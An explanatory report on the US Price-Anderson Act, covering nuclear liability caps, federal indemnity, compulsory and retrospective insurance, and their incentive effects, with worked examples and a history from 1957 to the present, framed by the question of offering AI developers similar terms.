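# The Price-Anderson Act: nuclear liability caps tied to licensing, and whether AI developers could be offered the same terms

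## How liability caps, indemnities and licences affect the incentive to be safe

The Price-Anderson Act is a 1957 United States law that limits what the nuclear industry must pay the public for a reactor accident and provides for funds to be available up to that limit. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives two reasons for the law. The public needed adequate funds to claim against, and the prospect of very large claims deterred private companies from entering the business. The NRC licenses and inspects US commercial reactors. The Act requires it to limit the liability of its reactor licensees (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the protection comes with the licence. Critics regard this as a subsidy that distorts energy markets. Supporters reply that victims might get less,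 or wait longer, if they had to rely on ordinary lawsuits.

A company that will never pay the full cost of an accident may do too little to prevent one. How much that matters depends on who pays the rest and on what terms.

### Who pays after an accident

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total that victims can recover for one accident. The liable company pays for damage up to the cap, and victims bear any losses above it unless someone else has agreed to help.

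An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's liability. If the federal government indemnifies a reactor owner, the victims keep their claim and taxpayers pay it. A backstop is a state promise to pay only the losses above what private insurance and the industry will pay. Under compulsory insurance, the owner must buy cover before it may operate. The insurer pays the victims up to the limit of the policy, and the owner contributes in advance through its premiums.

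All of this assumes a rule about who is liable and when. The legal economist Steven Shavell defines two such rules in *Liability for accidents* (2008). Under the negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the courts require, while under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. Most accident law uses the negligence rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

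Nuclear law usually also includes channelling, which directs all liability, or its whole cost, to one party. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear liability* lists the principles common to the international conventions and most national laws: the operator alone is liable, without proof of fault, up to a maximum amount, and must hold insurance or other funds to cover it. Germany, Switzerland and Japan are among the few countries with no maximum. The United States channels only the cost, so other parties can still be legally liable. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents government nuclear contractors, describes an "omnibus" feature, under which the operator's cover also pays for anyone else found liable, such as the maker of a faulty valve. In a large enough accident, defendants also give up certain defences, which brings the US system close to strict liability.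 Channelling simplifies claims, but it leaves the valve maker with little to fear from a lawsuit, so the incentive to be careful falls largely on the operator.

### The basic model

Economists usually analyse that incentive with a model that Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out with a nuclear utility as one of his examples. A firm chooses how much to spend on care, *c*. More care lowers *p*(*c*), the chance of an accident that would do damage *D*. From society's point of view the best choice makes the total of the two costs as small as possible:

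*c* + *p*(*c*) × *D*

The firm, however, cannot pay more than it owns, and need not pay more than the law demands. Call the lesser of its assets and any liability cap *K*. A strictly liable firm without insurance then minimises

*c* + *p*(*c*) × min(*D*, *K*)

where min(*D*, *K*) means whichever of the two is smaller. If *K* is at least as large as *D*, the two sums are identical and the firm takes the right amount of care out of self-interest. If *K* is smaller, the firm stops spending too early, at the point where another dollar of care saves it less than a dollar, although that dollar would still save the public more.

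A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause is judgment-proof, and liability beyond those assets does not deter it. Dari Mattiacci (2003) also uses the term for firms whose liability the law caps, because a cap, like a lack of assets, limits what a firm can be made to pay.

Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage to its neighbours. (This is far too high for a real reactor. *Capping Environmental Liability*, by Heyes and Liston-Heyes, gives estimates of around one in a million to one in 100,000 a year for the worst accidents at Canadian plants.) A safety measure costing $20 million a year would halve the chance to 0.5%. Expected damage would fall from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the measure would save society more than it costs. But the owner has assets of $2 billion and can lose no more than that in an accident.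 Its own expected loss would fall from $20 million a year to $10 million, so it would not adopt the measure, which costs twice what the owner would save.

The same arithmetic, with the same firm and the same measure, gives the following results under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who bears the $10 billion | Firm's yearly saving from the $20 million measure |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | Firm $2 billion, victims $8 billion | $10 million |
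| Cap of $500 million, no insurance | Firm $0.5 billion, victims $9.5 billion | $2.5 million |
| Cap of $6 billion, no insurance | Firm $2 billion, victims $8 billion | $10 million |
| Cap of $6 billion, compulsory insurance up to the cap, premium falls if the firm takes the measure | Insurer $6 billion, victims $4 billion | $30 million |
| Cap of $6 billion, compulsory insurance up to the cap, premium stays the same | Insurer $6 billion, victims $4 billion | Nothing |
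| Free state indemnity for all damage | State $10 billion | Nothing |

A liability cap below the firm's assets further weakens its already weak incentive to be safe. A cap above the firm's assets has no effect by itself, because bankruptcy already limits what the firm can pay to less than the cap. But a high cap combined with compulsory insurance can make the firm more careful than unlimited liability would, and in the table this is the only arrangement under which the firm takes the safety measure. Trout (2024) relies on this reasoning in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* to propose capped liability and compulsory insurance for AI developers. Even with insurance, the cap can lead the firm to reject a measure that would benefit society. If the measure cost $40 million, its benefit to society would still exceed its cost, but the firm would reject it because it would save only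 $30 million.

Limited liability distorts other decisions besides spending on precautions. Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out that once the damage from an accident has passed the cap, the operator owes nothing more for letting it grow. They add that a cap encourages companies to build too many plants. In the example, a plant that earns $50 million a year before accident costs is worth building for an owner who faces $20 million in expected liability, but even with the safety measure in place, it costs the owner and the public a combined $70 million.

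*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a review by an employee of an AI insurance company, cites studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling, as strong evidence that real judgment-proof firms take less care and that compulsory insurance can help. Trout adds that for companies with considerable assets, the problem arises only with very large accidents. The model leaves out things that worry a real owner, such as the loss of the plant itself, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

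### What a regulator or an insurer has to know

The obvious remedy is to make the safety measure a condition of the plant's operating licence. The firm must then spend the $20 million whether or not doing so saves it money, so the size of its assets no longer matters. But it is hard for the regulator to know which measures to require.

Suppose a second plant is in an unpopulated area, where the same accident would do $2 billion of damage. The measure would save only $10 million a year there, which is less than it costs. A regulator who cannot tell the two sites apart sees an average saving of $30 million and reasonably orders both owners to install it. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes this weakness of regulation. The regulator sets one standard to suit the average firm, so safer firms do too much and more dangerous firms do too little.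 Liability avoids this problem because each firm knows its own risks, but a firm may not have to pay for the harm it causes, either because it lacks the assets or because nobody sues.

Shavell concludes that it is usually best to use both liability and regulation, with a somewhat lower standard than regulation alone would need, because firms that pose larger risks will exceed it to avoid liability. But in his model, liability adds nothing if firms' assets are so small relative to the possible damage that none would voluntarily exceed the standard. A reactor owner facing damage many times its worth is close to that case, so its safety depends mostly on how good the regulator is.

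A licence also does not stop too many plants from being built. If the owner in the example is required to take the measure, the owner's costs are $30 million a year ($20 million for the measure and $10 million in expected liability). The owner will still build a plant that earns $50 million a year, even though its social cost is $70 million.

Insurance can deal with both problems if the insurer can see what the firm does. At a fair price, cover for $6 billion costs $60 million a year without the measure and $30 million with it. This gives the owner a reason to take the measure, and to abandon a plant that cannot earn enough to pay its premium. The insurer needs to know whether the measure is in place and how much it lowers the chance of an accident, whereas a regulator enforcing a rule needs to know only whether the measure is in place. Shavell's 1986 paper distinguishes equipment, which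 an inspector can often check cheaply, from behaviour, such as how well a utility trains its operators.

When an insurer cannot observe how careful its client is, insurance weakens the client's incentive to take care, because someone else will bear part of the loss. This is called moral hazard. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. Without insurance, the utility would have its own $200 million to lose. With the policy, it might skip extra inspections or better training if neither would change its premium or its cover. Insurers also do not always use the information they could get. Trout's review records cases in which they underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking that did more to protect clients from lawsuits than to prevent harm.

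A state that trusts neither inspectors nor insurers can require owners to have more money at stake. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares this approach with mandatory insurance. In the example, allowing only firms with more than $4 billion to run the plant would be enough to make them take the safety measure without monitoring. The rule would also exclude smaller firms that could have paid a fair premium and run a worthwhile plant. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance is better if insurers can observe how much care firms take. If they cannot, either policy may be better.

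### The state as an unpaid insurer

In the comparison so far, victims bear any loss that the firm and its insurer do not pay. In practice, a government is unlikely to leave thousands of evacuated families with nothing. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that a state cannot credibly promise to withhold relief after a major disaster or to let a critical industry collapse, so it is exposed to the loss whether or not it has formally agreed to cover it.

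Japanese law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, yet compensation for people evacuated after the 2011 Fukushima accident has come through a corporation that the state set up for the purpose. The total had passed ¥11 trillion by late 2025, according to *Liability for Nuclear Damage* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

In the worked example, a state that would cover the missing $8 billion bears an expected cost of $80 million a year, but collects no premium and sets no terms. An explicit indemnity should therefore often be compared with this implicit one, since making firms pay for everything may not be possible. This is the best argument for a formal scheme, but it is a good one only if the state charges for the cover or demands something in return, because a free, unconditional indemnity turns a likely rescue into a certain one.

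### Conditions on entry, price and payment

A state or an insurer can attach safety conditions at three points, and they have different effects.

A licence is well suited to setting a standard that a firm must meet before it gets any liability protection. After that, its effect on safety depends on whether anyone keeps checking and what happens if the firm falls below the standard. According to the Congressional Research Service, reactor owners whom the NRC indemnifies keep that coverage as long as they continue to operate. Losing a licence would stop an owner's future business, which is a serious threat, but that is different from losing cover for an accident that has already happened.

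A price gives a continuous incentive to be safe if it varies with risk. But Trout notes that the government based its fees for early nuclear indemnities on a plant's maximum power output, so once an owner had chosen the reactor's size, taking more care could not lower the fee.

The third point comes after the accident, when an insurer or the state can refuse to pay because the firm broke the terms. Suppose the owner with $2 billion loses its cover if the measure is missing. With the measure, it loses nothing in an accident. Without it, it has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, an expected loss of $20 million a year. That loss is twice what the measure would save the owner under strict liability, and exactly what the measure costs. The incentive is stronger because compliance removes the owner's loss completely, whereas under strict liability it only makes the loss less likely. Shavell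 found the same advantage in the negligence rule. But a refusal to pay also harms the victims, who did nothing wrong and can now recover at most $2 billion. A scheme can avoid this by paying them first and then recovering the money from the firm, up to what the firm has.

A company may have to prove a great deal to obtain protection from liability and yet keep all of it after serious misconduct. Some writers now propose similar terms for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Would these terms make those companies more careful, and could anyone check their safety well enough to enforce the conditions?

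## The first reactors, 1957 to 1982: a federal indemnity that was phased out

Congress ended the federal monopoly on nuclear power in 1954, but private companies that wanted to run reactors could not buy enough insurance. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, insurers were reluctant because one accident could cause a catastrophic loss, nobody could predict how often that would happen, and a handful of reactors would bring in little premium income and leave little room to spread the risk.

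The insurers responded by pooling their capacity. In a pool, many companies back the same policy and each agrees to pay a fixed share of any claim. If 120 companies each risk $500,000, for example, together they can offer a $60 million policy that none of them would write alone. In 1957, $60 million was the most the whole industry would offer. That figure reflected how much the insurers were willing to lose, and had little to do with how much damage a reactor could cause. (By 1975 there were two pools. Today one, American Nuclear Insurers, writes every US nuclear liability policy.)

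A government study of the same year put the possible damage far higher. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740, came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors until the NRC took over in 1975. It calculated the effects of the worst possible accident at a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. Its estimates went as high as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, adds that the study placed the reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city. The AEC judged such an accident extremely unlikely, but the study did not properly calculate the probability, which an insurer would have needed to set a price.

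A company with $60 million of insurance therefore faced possible claims more than 100 times as large. Utilities and equipment suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless lawmakers limited their liability. They had an interest in saying so, and some utilities had applied for construction permits before any such law existed. Better evidence came in the mid-1970s, as the law neared expiry. Reactor manufacturers began to insist on clauses letting them cancel contracts if Congress left them exposed to unlimited liability, according to a congressional report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *12/31/75 HR8631 Price-Anderson Act Amendments* (1975).

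### The bargain of 1957

The U.S. Congress set the original terms in *Public Law 85-256* (1957). The AEC had to make financial protection, meaning insurance or equivalent funds, a condition of every reactor licence. The owner of a large reactor, one that could generate at least 100,000 kilowatts of electricity, had to hold the maximum amount available from private sources. The AEC then had to indemnify the owner, and anyone else who might be liable, for up to $500 million more per accident. The law capped total liability at the sum of the two amounts, which was $560 million for a large reactor in 1957.

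The cap was 8% of WASH-740's highest estimate for property damage alone. Legal costs came out of the same money, which left less for victims. If claims were likely to exceed the cap, a federal court could divide the money among the victims and set some aside for injuries that had not yet appeared.

The law dealt with safety separately. An expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had to review every application for a power reactor, and the AEC had to hold a hearing on it. Nearly every design was new, so the reviewers had few settled standards and judged each reactor individually.

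An owner had to pass this review to get the indemnity, but keeping it was much easier. The law excludes acts of war, workers' compensation claims and damage to the plant itself from covered liability, but it does not exclude liability because the owner was careless or broke a safety rule. The indemnity agreement also lasted as long as the licence, which for a power reactor was usually 40 years.

The AEC could offer indemnity agreements only for licences issued before August 1967. After that date, existing plants would keep their cover, but Congress would have to decide again whether new ones needed it.

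### A fee based on size

In return for the indemnity, owners paid the government $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat that the licence allowed the reactor to produce. A reactor that generates about 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, which is 3,000 units of a thousand kilowatts. Its owner therefore paid

3,000 × $30 = $90,000 a year

for up to $500 million of cover. The owner of a reactor the size of the one in WASH-740 would have paid $15,000 for the same amount.

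Teno Roncalio, a Wyoming congressman who opposed renewing the law in 1975, called the fee "hardly more than a pittance" compared with private insurance rates. A fee of $90,000 a year would cover the expected cost if each reactor caused a $500 million loss no more than once in about 5,600 years. The government's Reactor Safety Study, published a few days before Roncalio wrote, estimated that a group of 100 reactors had about a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident causing $150 million of damage, and that larger accidents were less likely. That is one in 100,000 for each reactor, so the expected cost of the federal layer would be less than $5,000 per reactor a year. A private insurer would have charged more than the expected cost, because the estimate might be wrong and because it would have to keep money ready for a huge claim. Roncalio's comparison with private rates is fair, but it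 does not show that the government was likely to lose money.

The government's method of setting the fee is easier to criticise because, as Trout pointed out, licensees could not lower the fee by taking more care. For one class of licence, the 1957 law let the AEC consider a reactor's type, location and other hazards. But NRC's *§ 140.7 Fees*, the schedule for reactor licensees, uses only the reactor's heat output and the size of the federal layer.

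Suppose a large reactor has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $7 billion of damage, and better operator training would halve that chance. Under the 1957 terms, the training would reduce expected losses as follows.

| Who bears the loss | Share of the $7 billion | Yearly saving from the training |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60 million | $3,000 |
| Federal government | $500 million | $25,000 |
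| Victims | $6.44 billion | $322,000 |

The training was worth $350,000 a year to society, but the owner's fee was $90,000 with or without it. Even a fee that tracked risk perfectly would have passed on to the owner only the government's $25,000 share of that benefit, or 7%. The cap was a much bigger problem, because it left most of the loss with people who had no say in how the owner trained its operators. The owner would still lose the reactor in such an accident, which was probably a stronger reason to be careful than anything in the table.

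### The waiver of defences in 1966

The 1957 law provided money for victims but did not make it easier for them to win their cases, and many states still required them to prove that someone was at fault. In 1966 Congress let the AEC require companies to give up certain legal defences in advance, through their insurance policies and indemnity agreements. The waiver takes effect only if the regulator declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which the Congressional Research Service describes as one with a severe radioactive release. The rules for that decision are in the NRC's *Part 140—Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*.

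After such a declaration, a company can no longer argue that it took proper care or that the victim's own conduct contributed to the harm. Charities and public bodies also lose any special immunity from being sued. Under the 1966 terms, a company could object that a victim had sued too late only if the suit came more than ten years after the accident, or more than three years after the victim learned of the injury and its cause. Congress extended the ten-year limit to twenty years in 1975 and removed it in 1988, but kept the three-year rule.

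Victims must still prove that they suffered a loss, how large it was, and that the released radioactive material caused it. Causation can be very difficult to prove for someone who develops cancer decades later. After a smaller accident, ordinary state law applies, including any requirement to prove fault.

The waiver helped victims more than it improved safety. It made claims easier to win, but insurers and the government would pay them, so a careless owner had little more to lose than before.

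### Replacing the government's money

A 1965 amendment had already begun to shrink the federal layer. Each dollar of private insurance above $60 million replaced a dollar of federal indemnity, while the cap stayed at $560 million. By 1975 the insurance pools were offering $125 million, which left the government responsible for $435 million. At that pace, the federal layer would have lasted another 120 years.

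The insurers' pools proposed a faster way, and Congress adopted a modified version in December 1975. If damage exceeded the private policy, the owner of every large reactor would have to pay a share of the excess, up to a fixed amount per reactor, no matter whose plant had the accident. Owners would pay this retrospective premium only after an accident. The law allowed that amount to be set between $2 million and $5 million. The congressional committee feared that a higher figure would make it harder for small utilities to raise capital.

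The committee expected 116 large reactors by 1982. At $5 million each, it calculated, the federal layer would disappear in 1980. The industry grew more slowly than that, but private insurance grew faster than the committee had assumed. The $5 million figure applied when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, in November 1982, and Arceneaux and colleagues give the sum:

80 × $5 million + $160 million of private insurance = $560 million

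| | Private insurance | Payments from all owners | Federal indemnity | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1975, before the amendments | $125 million | None | $435 million | $560 million |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million |

The owners' payments thus replaced four-fifths of the original federal layer, and growth in private insurance replaced the rest. The choice of $5 million mattered because at $2 million per reactor, it would have taken 200 reactors to reach the same total, and the country had only 110 in operation in 1996. After 1982 the cap could finally rise, by $5 million for each new reactor.

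By 1982 the industry had taken over the whole $560 million cap, which inflation had made easier. Arceneaux and colleagues put the value of $560 million, in 2019 prices, at about $5 billion in 1957 but only $1.48 billion in 1982, a loss of about 70%. If the cap had kept up with inflation, the industry's money would have covered less than a third of it.

The new arrangement also did little to reward an owner for running its own plant safely. Suppose each of the 80 reactors has a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to require the full payment. An owner with one reactor would pay an average of $40,000 a year, but only $500 of that comes from the risk at its own plant, so halving that risk would save it $250. Almost all of its expected cost depends on how carefully the other owners run their reactors, so it has a good reason to want someone to inspect them.

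Suppliers did not have to contribute anything. Roncalio quoted William Kriegsman, a former AEC member, who thought that without the Act nuclear valves would come off the assembly line "in a lot better shape".

### How far the government withdrew

Roncalio also doubted that the government was really ending its role. He pointed out that victims would have to wait while the NRC collected money from dozens of utilities, and that the government would have to pay if any of them defaulted. The law made the NRC the guarantor of these payments, but allowed it to recover the money through a claim on the owner's plant and revenues. The NRC could also include a term that automatically revoked a defaulting owner's licence. These penalties are unusually strong for the Act, and they apply to an owner that fails to pay its share even if it has run its reactor safely.

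In the same amendments, Congress made a larger promise to review any accident whose damage exceeded the cap and take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public. The committee had said much the same in 1957 and 1965, when it described the cap mainly as a way to bring a disaster back before Congress. The promise does not commit the government to any particular sum, but it makes the government the likely payer for the worst accidents. Owners had paid a fee for the explicit $500 million indemnity, which was gone by 1982, but the NRC's fee schedule has no charge for this implicit backstop above the cap.

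While it lasted, the explicit indemnity for commercial reactors cost the government very little. The congressional report of 1975 records no accident that had led to an indemnity payment for injury to the public, and private insurance was enough to pay the claims from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The known payments come from a separate indemnity for government contractors. Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, puts them at about $1.5 million by 1988, including $266,000 after a 1961 reactor accident in Idaho. (A 1975 letter in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file gives only $70,000 for the 1961 accident.)

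The fees did not bring in much either. In 1975, 54 reactors had operating licences. If each had produced 3,000 megawatts of heat, their owners would have paid a total of $4.9 million a year, and many of the reactors were smaller.

This record is too short to show whether the fee was high enough. Even if 80 reactors had run continuously from 1957 to 1982, they would have accumulated only 2,000 reactor-years of operation, and the true total was much lower. The fee breaks even at one full loss every 5,600 reactor-years, and at that rate the most likely result was no claim.

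### What made the withdrawal possible

The government could phase out its indemnity because there were eventually enough reactors for a charge on each one to replace it. In 1957 there were only a few, so a charge of $5 million per reactor would have raised very little. Insurers also became willing to risk more as years passed without a large claim. The insurance pool's limit reached $160 million by 1982, and the Congressional Research Service gives the present figure as $500 million per site.

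The 1957 law also helped because it required owners of large reactors to hold the maximum insurance available, so their obligations could grow without a new agreement for each plant. In 1975 Congress told the NRC to count the new shared payments as available insurance. The committee expected the NRC to use its existing powers to include owners who already had licences, since leaving them out would have delayed the end of the federal indemnity.

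The Act's expiry dates gave Congress a reason to change its terms. Congress reduced the federal layer in the 1965 renewal and arranged to phase it out in the 1975 renewal. Companies planning new plants needed each renewal, which made it harder for them to refuse a larger share of the cost. Small reactors and university reactors stayed outside the owners' scheme and kept a federal indemnity. The most recent renewal, in 2024, runs until the end of 2065, according to the NRC, so the next deadline is four decades away.

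## Large reactors today: the licence, the insurance layers and the cap

The owners of large US reactors now fund all the cover the Act requires of them, and the sums are far larger than in 1982. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. After a serious accident, the owners of 95 reactors would also contribute up to $158 million per reactor. This makes about $15.5 billion available to victims, which is also the cap on liability. A company gets this protection through its NRC licence.

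### What the NRC checks

An applicant must show how its plant would behave in a range of accidents, and how it will train operators, control the quality of construction and handle an emergency. NRC staff review the design and the site. Before the plant can run, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the reactor will not endanger the public. Inspectors then work at the site. The licence also sets technical limits, so that the operator must shut the reactor down if, for instance, a vital pump is out of service for too long. The NRC can also order a shutdown and suspend or revoke the licence.

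The Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, still makes insurance a separate condition of the licence. The eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (2026) contains the detailed NRC rules, known as Part 140. An owner files a copy of its policy, and the NRC records its approval in the licence. At least 30 days before a policy ends, the owner must show that it has renewed the policy or found other cover. If the cover falls short, the NRC may suspend or revoke the licence.

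The owner must also prove every year that it could pay its retrospective premium. It can do so with a bond, a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or certified accounts showing that it could raise the cash within three months.

An owner gets the cap by passing the NRC's safety review, showing proof of insurance and signing the standard indemnity agreement. The NRC makes no separate decision about whether the owner deserves it.

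In 2026 the NRC proposed large changes to the safety conditions. A proposed rule issued on July 1 contains 17 measures, by Power Magazine's count, on subjects from siting and quality assurance to emergency preparedness. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* reports that licence renewals would last 40 years instead of 20. A second proposal would remove the instruction to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" but leave the dose limits unchanged, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

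Power Magazine's list of rules for the licensing proposal does not include Part 140, so owners would keep the same cap and insurance duties under different safety conditions. In July 2026, Part 140 still contained the 2025 sums. The NRC last raised the retrospective premium for inflation in 2023 and must adjust it at least every five years, so the next change is due by 2028.

### The two layers

The primary layer is a $500 million policy from American Nuclear Insurers. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million. At that price, the insurers would break even if each such site caused a full $500 million loss about once every 450 years, ignoring their expenses and investment income. A site with three reactors has the same amount of cover as a site with one.

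The insurers hold part of each premium in reserve. Under the specimen policy printed with Part 140, they refund some of it ten years later if claims have been low. The size of the refund depends on claims against the whole industry, and each owner's share depends on how much it paid in, not on how well it runs its plant.

The second layer is the retrospective premium. Congress raised the maximum from $5 million per reactor to $63 million in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and inflation adjustments have since brought it to $158.026 million. The 95 reactors in the scheme are the 94 in operation and San Onofre 1, a closed reactor in California that still takes part. If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, owners pay a surcharge of up to 5%, which brings the most they can owe to $165.9 million per reactor. The cap is therefore

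$500 million + 95 × $158.0 million = $15.5 billion

or, with the surcharge,

$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million = $16.3 billion

The cap does not depend on how much damage an accident could do. It was $13.4 billion in October 2020, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. It falls by about $158 million, before the surcharge, whenever a reactor leaves the scheme.

### From the accident to the first payments

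People living near a damaged reactor could not claim on their own insurance, because US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Under the Act, they could claim for injury, damaged or unusable property, and living expenses during an evacuation. The same money would cover a state's extra emergency costs. Insurers can make emergency payments immediately, without asking recipients to give up any later claim.

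Lawsuits go to the federal district court for the area where the accident happened. If someone sues in a state court, the defendant or the NRC can have the case moved.

Whether victims can recover without proving fault depends on the NRC declaring an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Part 140 sets two tests, and the accident must meet both:

- **Release.** Someone off the site received, or could have received, a large dose, such as 20 rems to the whole body. That is four times the annual limit for US nuclear workers. Heavy contamination of land outside the site also counts.
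- **Damage.** Five people off the site died or went to hospital with radiation injuries within 30 days, or damage off the site reached $5 million in total. Lower totals are enough if one person lost $2.5 million, or if at least 50 people lost $5,000 each and $1 million between them.

The dollar amounts date from 1968, so inflation has made the damage test, but not the radiation test, much easier to meet. If the NRC publicly asks for information about an accident and then makes no decision within 90 days, the accident does not qualify unless the NRC extends the deadline.

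The insurers pay claims from the primary layer first. Once claims exceed $500 million, or seem likely to, the insurers bill the owners of all 95 reactors. The eCFR's *Appendix I* (2026), a sample policy for this second layer, gives owners at least 60 days to pay. They owe the same amount for each reactor, up to $24.7 million a year. The NRC can let an owner in financial difficulty pay less at first and the rest later, with interest.

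Arceneaux and colleagues report an analysis of company accounts that found owners could afford $20 million to $50 million a year. The present limit per reactor is near the bottom of that range, but a company with ten reactors would owe $247 million a year.

If the NRC has to pay an owner's share, an owner that can afford to reimburse it has 120 days to do so. If the owner misses that deadline, the NRC will move to suspend its licence for 30 days, and can then terminate it.

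When total claims may exceed the cap, insurers and owners can pay out only 15% of the cap, about $2.4 billion, until the court approves how to divide the rest.

### A $10 billion accident and a $40 billion accident

Both examples are within the range that plant owners have estimated. Arceneaux and colleagues collected owners' estimates for the most costly accident at their own plants, and the off-site economic damage ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The table assumes that everyone pays, and counts legal costs as part of the damage.

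| | $10 billion accident | $40 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary layer | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | $9.50 billion | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | None | $0.75 billion |
| Left above the cap | None | $23.74 billion |
| Cost per reactor | $100 million | $165.9 million |
| Annual instalments | 5 | 7 |

Owners can provide about $2.35 billion a year, at $24.7 million for each of 95 reactors. For the $10 billion accident, four full instalments raise $9.39 billion, and a small fifth payment covers the rest. The $40 billion accident takes six full instalments and part of a seventh.

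Many victims would need money sooner than that. In the first year, the two layers would provide only $2.85 billion, even if claims for the full $10 billion were ready to pay. Under the Act, the NRC must fill the gap by asking Congress for an advance, or by borrowing from the Treasury if Congress has approved it. Later premiums would repay the money with interest. Even if damages were well below the cap, paying victims on time could therefore require a vote in Congress.

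After the $40 billion accident, the industry's money would cover about 41% of the damage. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay no more per reactor than any other owner. If it had only one reactor, it would pay $165.9 million, or 0.4% of the damage. After the $10 billion accident, it would pay 1% of the damage.

The cap might be higher for an accident at several reactors on one site, but this is doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates a cap of $47.8 billion for an accident at three reactors by counting the second layer three times. But the eCFR's *Form of indemnity agreement with licensees furnishing insurance policies* (2026) defines a nuclear incident to include a "series of occurrences at the location". If a court followed that definition, three damaged reactors on one site would probably count as one incident, with a cap of $16.3 billion.

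### Who pays above the cap

For large reactors, neither the Act nor the standard agreement requires the federal government to automatically pay awards above the limit, though some summaries imply that it does. The Congressional Research Service, for example, writes that the NRC indemnifies its licensees against such awards.

Under the Act, the NRC must indemnify an owner only if it requires less than $560 million of financial protection from that owner. It requires about $15.5 billion for a large reactor. The standard agreement also limits the government's payment to the lowest of several amounts, one of which is $560 million minus the required financial protection. For a large reactor that amount is negative, so the government owes nothing.

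Owners of large reactors still sign this "indemnity agreement", which may explain the confusion. It contains the waiver of legal defences and allows the NRC to pay a defaulting owner's premium and recover the money from the owner.

Arceneaux and colleagues agree that the government no longer indemnifies large reactors "except in certain scenarios". A closed reactor may be an exception. The NRC has let owners reduce their cover while they dismantle a plant, and has considered setting a standard level of $100 million and letting them leave the second layer. Under the Act's formula, that seems to restore a federal indemnity of up to $460 million.

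If an operating reactor has an accident, victims bear any losses above the cap unless Congress acts. An international convention would add about $57 million, a small fraction of the $23.7 billion left uncovered in the larger example.

In 1988 Congress strengthened its earlier promise to help, and the Act now commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation". Within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the cap, the President must send Congress an estimate of the shortfall, possible sources of money and at least one plan for paying all valid claims. Special rules limit how long the Senate can delay a vote. But the Act sets aside no money, and Congress could reject every plan.

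Congress could also pass a new tax on reactor owners to pay for the excess. The Act states that the cap, which protects owners from lawsuits, does not prevent such a tax. Spread equally over 95 reactors, $23.7 billion would be about $250 million each. The tax would probably fall on careful and careless owners alike.

### Smaller reactors and modular plants

The federal indemnity survives for reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity. They do not join the second layer, and their insurance requirement is much lower. For most power reactors of this size, Part 140 uses the formula

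required cover = $185 × heat output in kilowatts × population factor

The population factor ranges from 1 in a thinly populated area to 2 in a crowded one. The required cover cannot be less than $4.5 million or more than $74 million. A reactor producing 250 megawatts of heat would need $46.3 million of cover in a thinly populated area and the maximum of $74 million in a crowded one.

The government then indemnifies the owner for up to $500 million, less any amount by which the required insurance exceeds $60 million. With $74 million of insurance, the federal share is $486 million and the cap is $560 million. The owner of the 250-megawatt reactor would pay $7,500 a year for this indemnity, at the rate of $30 per thousand kilowatts that Congress set in 1957.

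Under a rule Congress made in 2005, several reactors at one plant count as a single large reactor if each can generate between 100 and 300 megawatts of electricity and the whole plant no more than 1,300. In the Congressional Research Service's example, the owner of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident at any covered plant. Without the rule, it would owe up to $995.6 million.

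Plants with even smaller units get a different result. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Since each is below 100 megawatts, the plant stays out of the second layer, and one policy of at most $74 million can cover all six. Compare it with a single reactor of the same total output, 462 megawatts, after an accident that does $2 billion of damage:

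| Who pays | One 462-megawatt reactor | Six 77-megawatt reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $500 million | $74 million |
| Owners of all large reactors | $1,500 million | Nothing |
| Federal government | Nothing | $486 million |
| Left above the cap | Nothing | $1,440 million |

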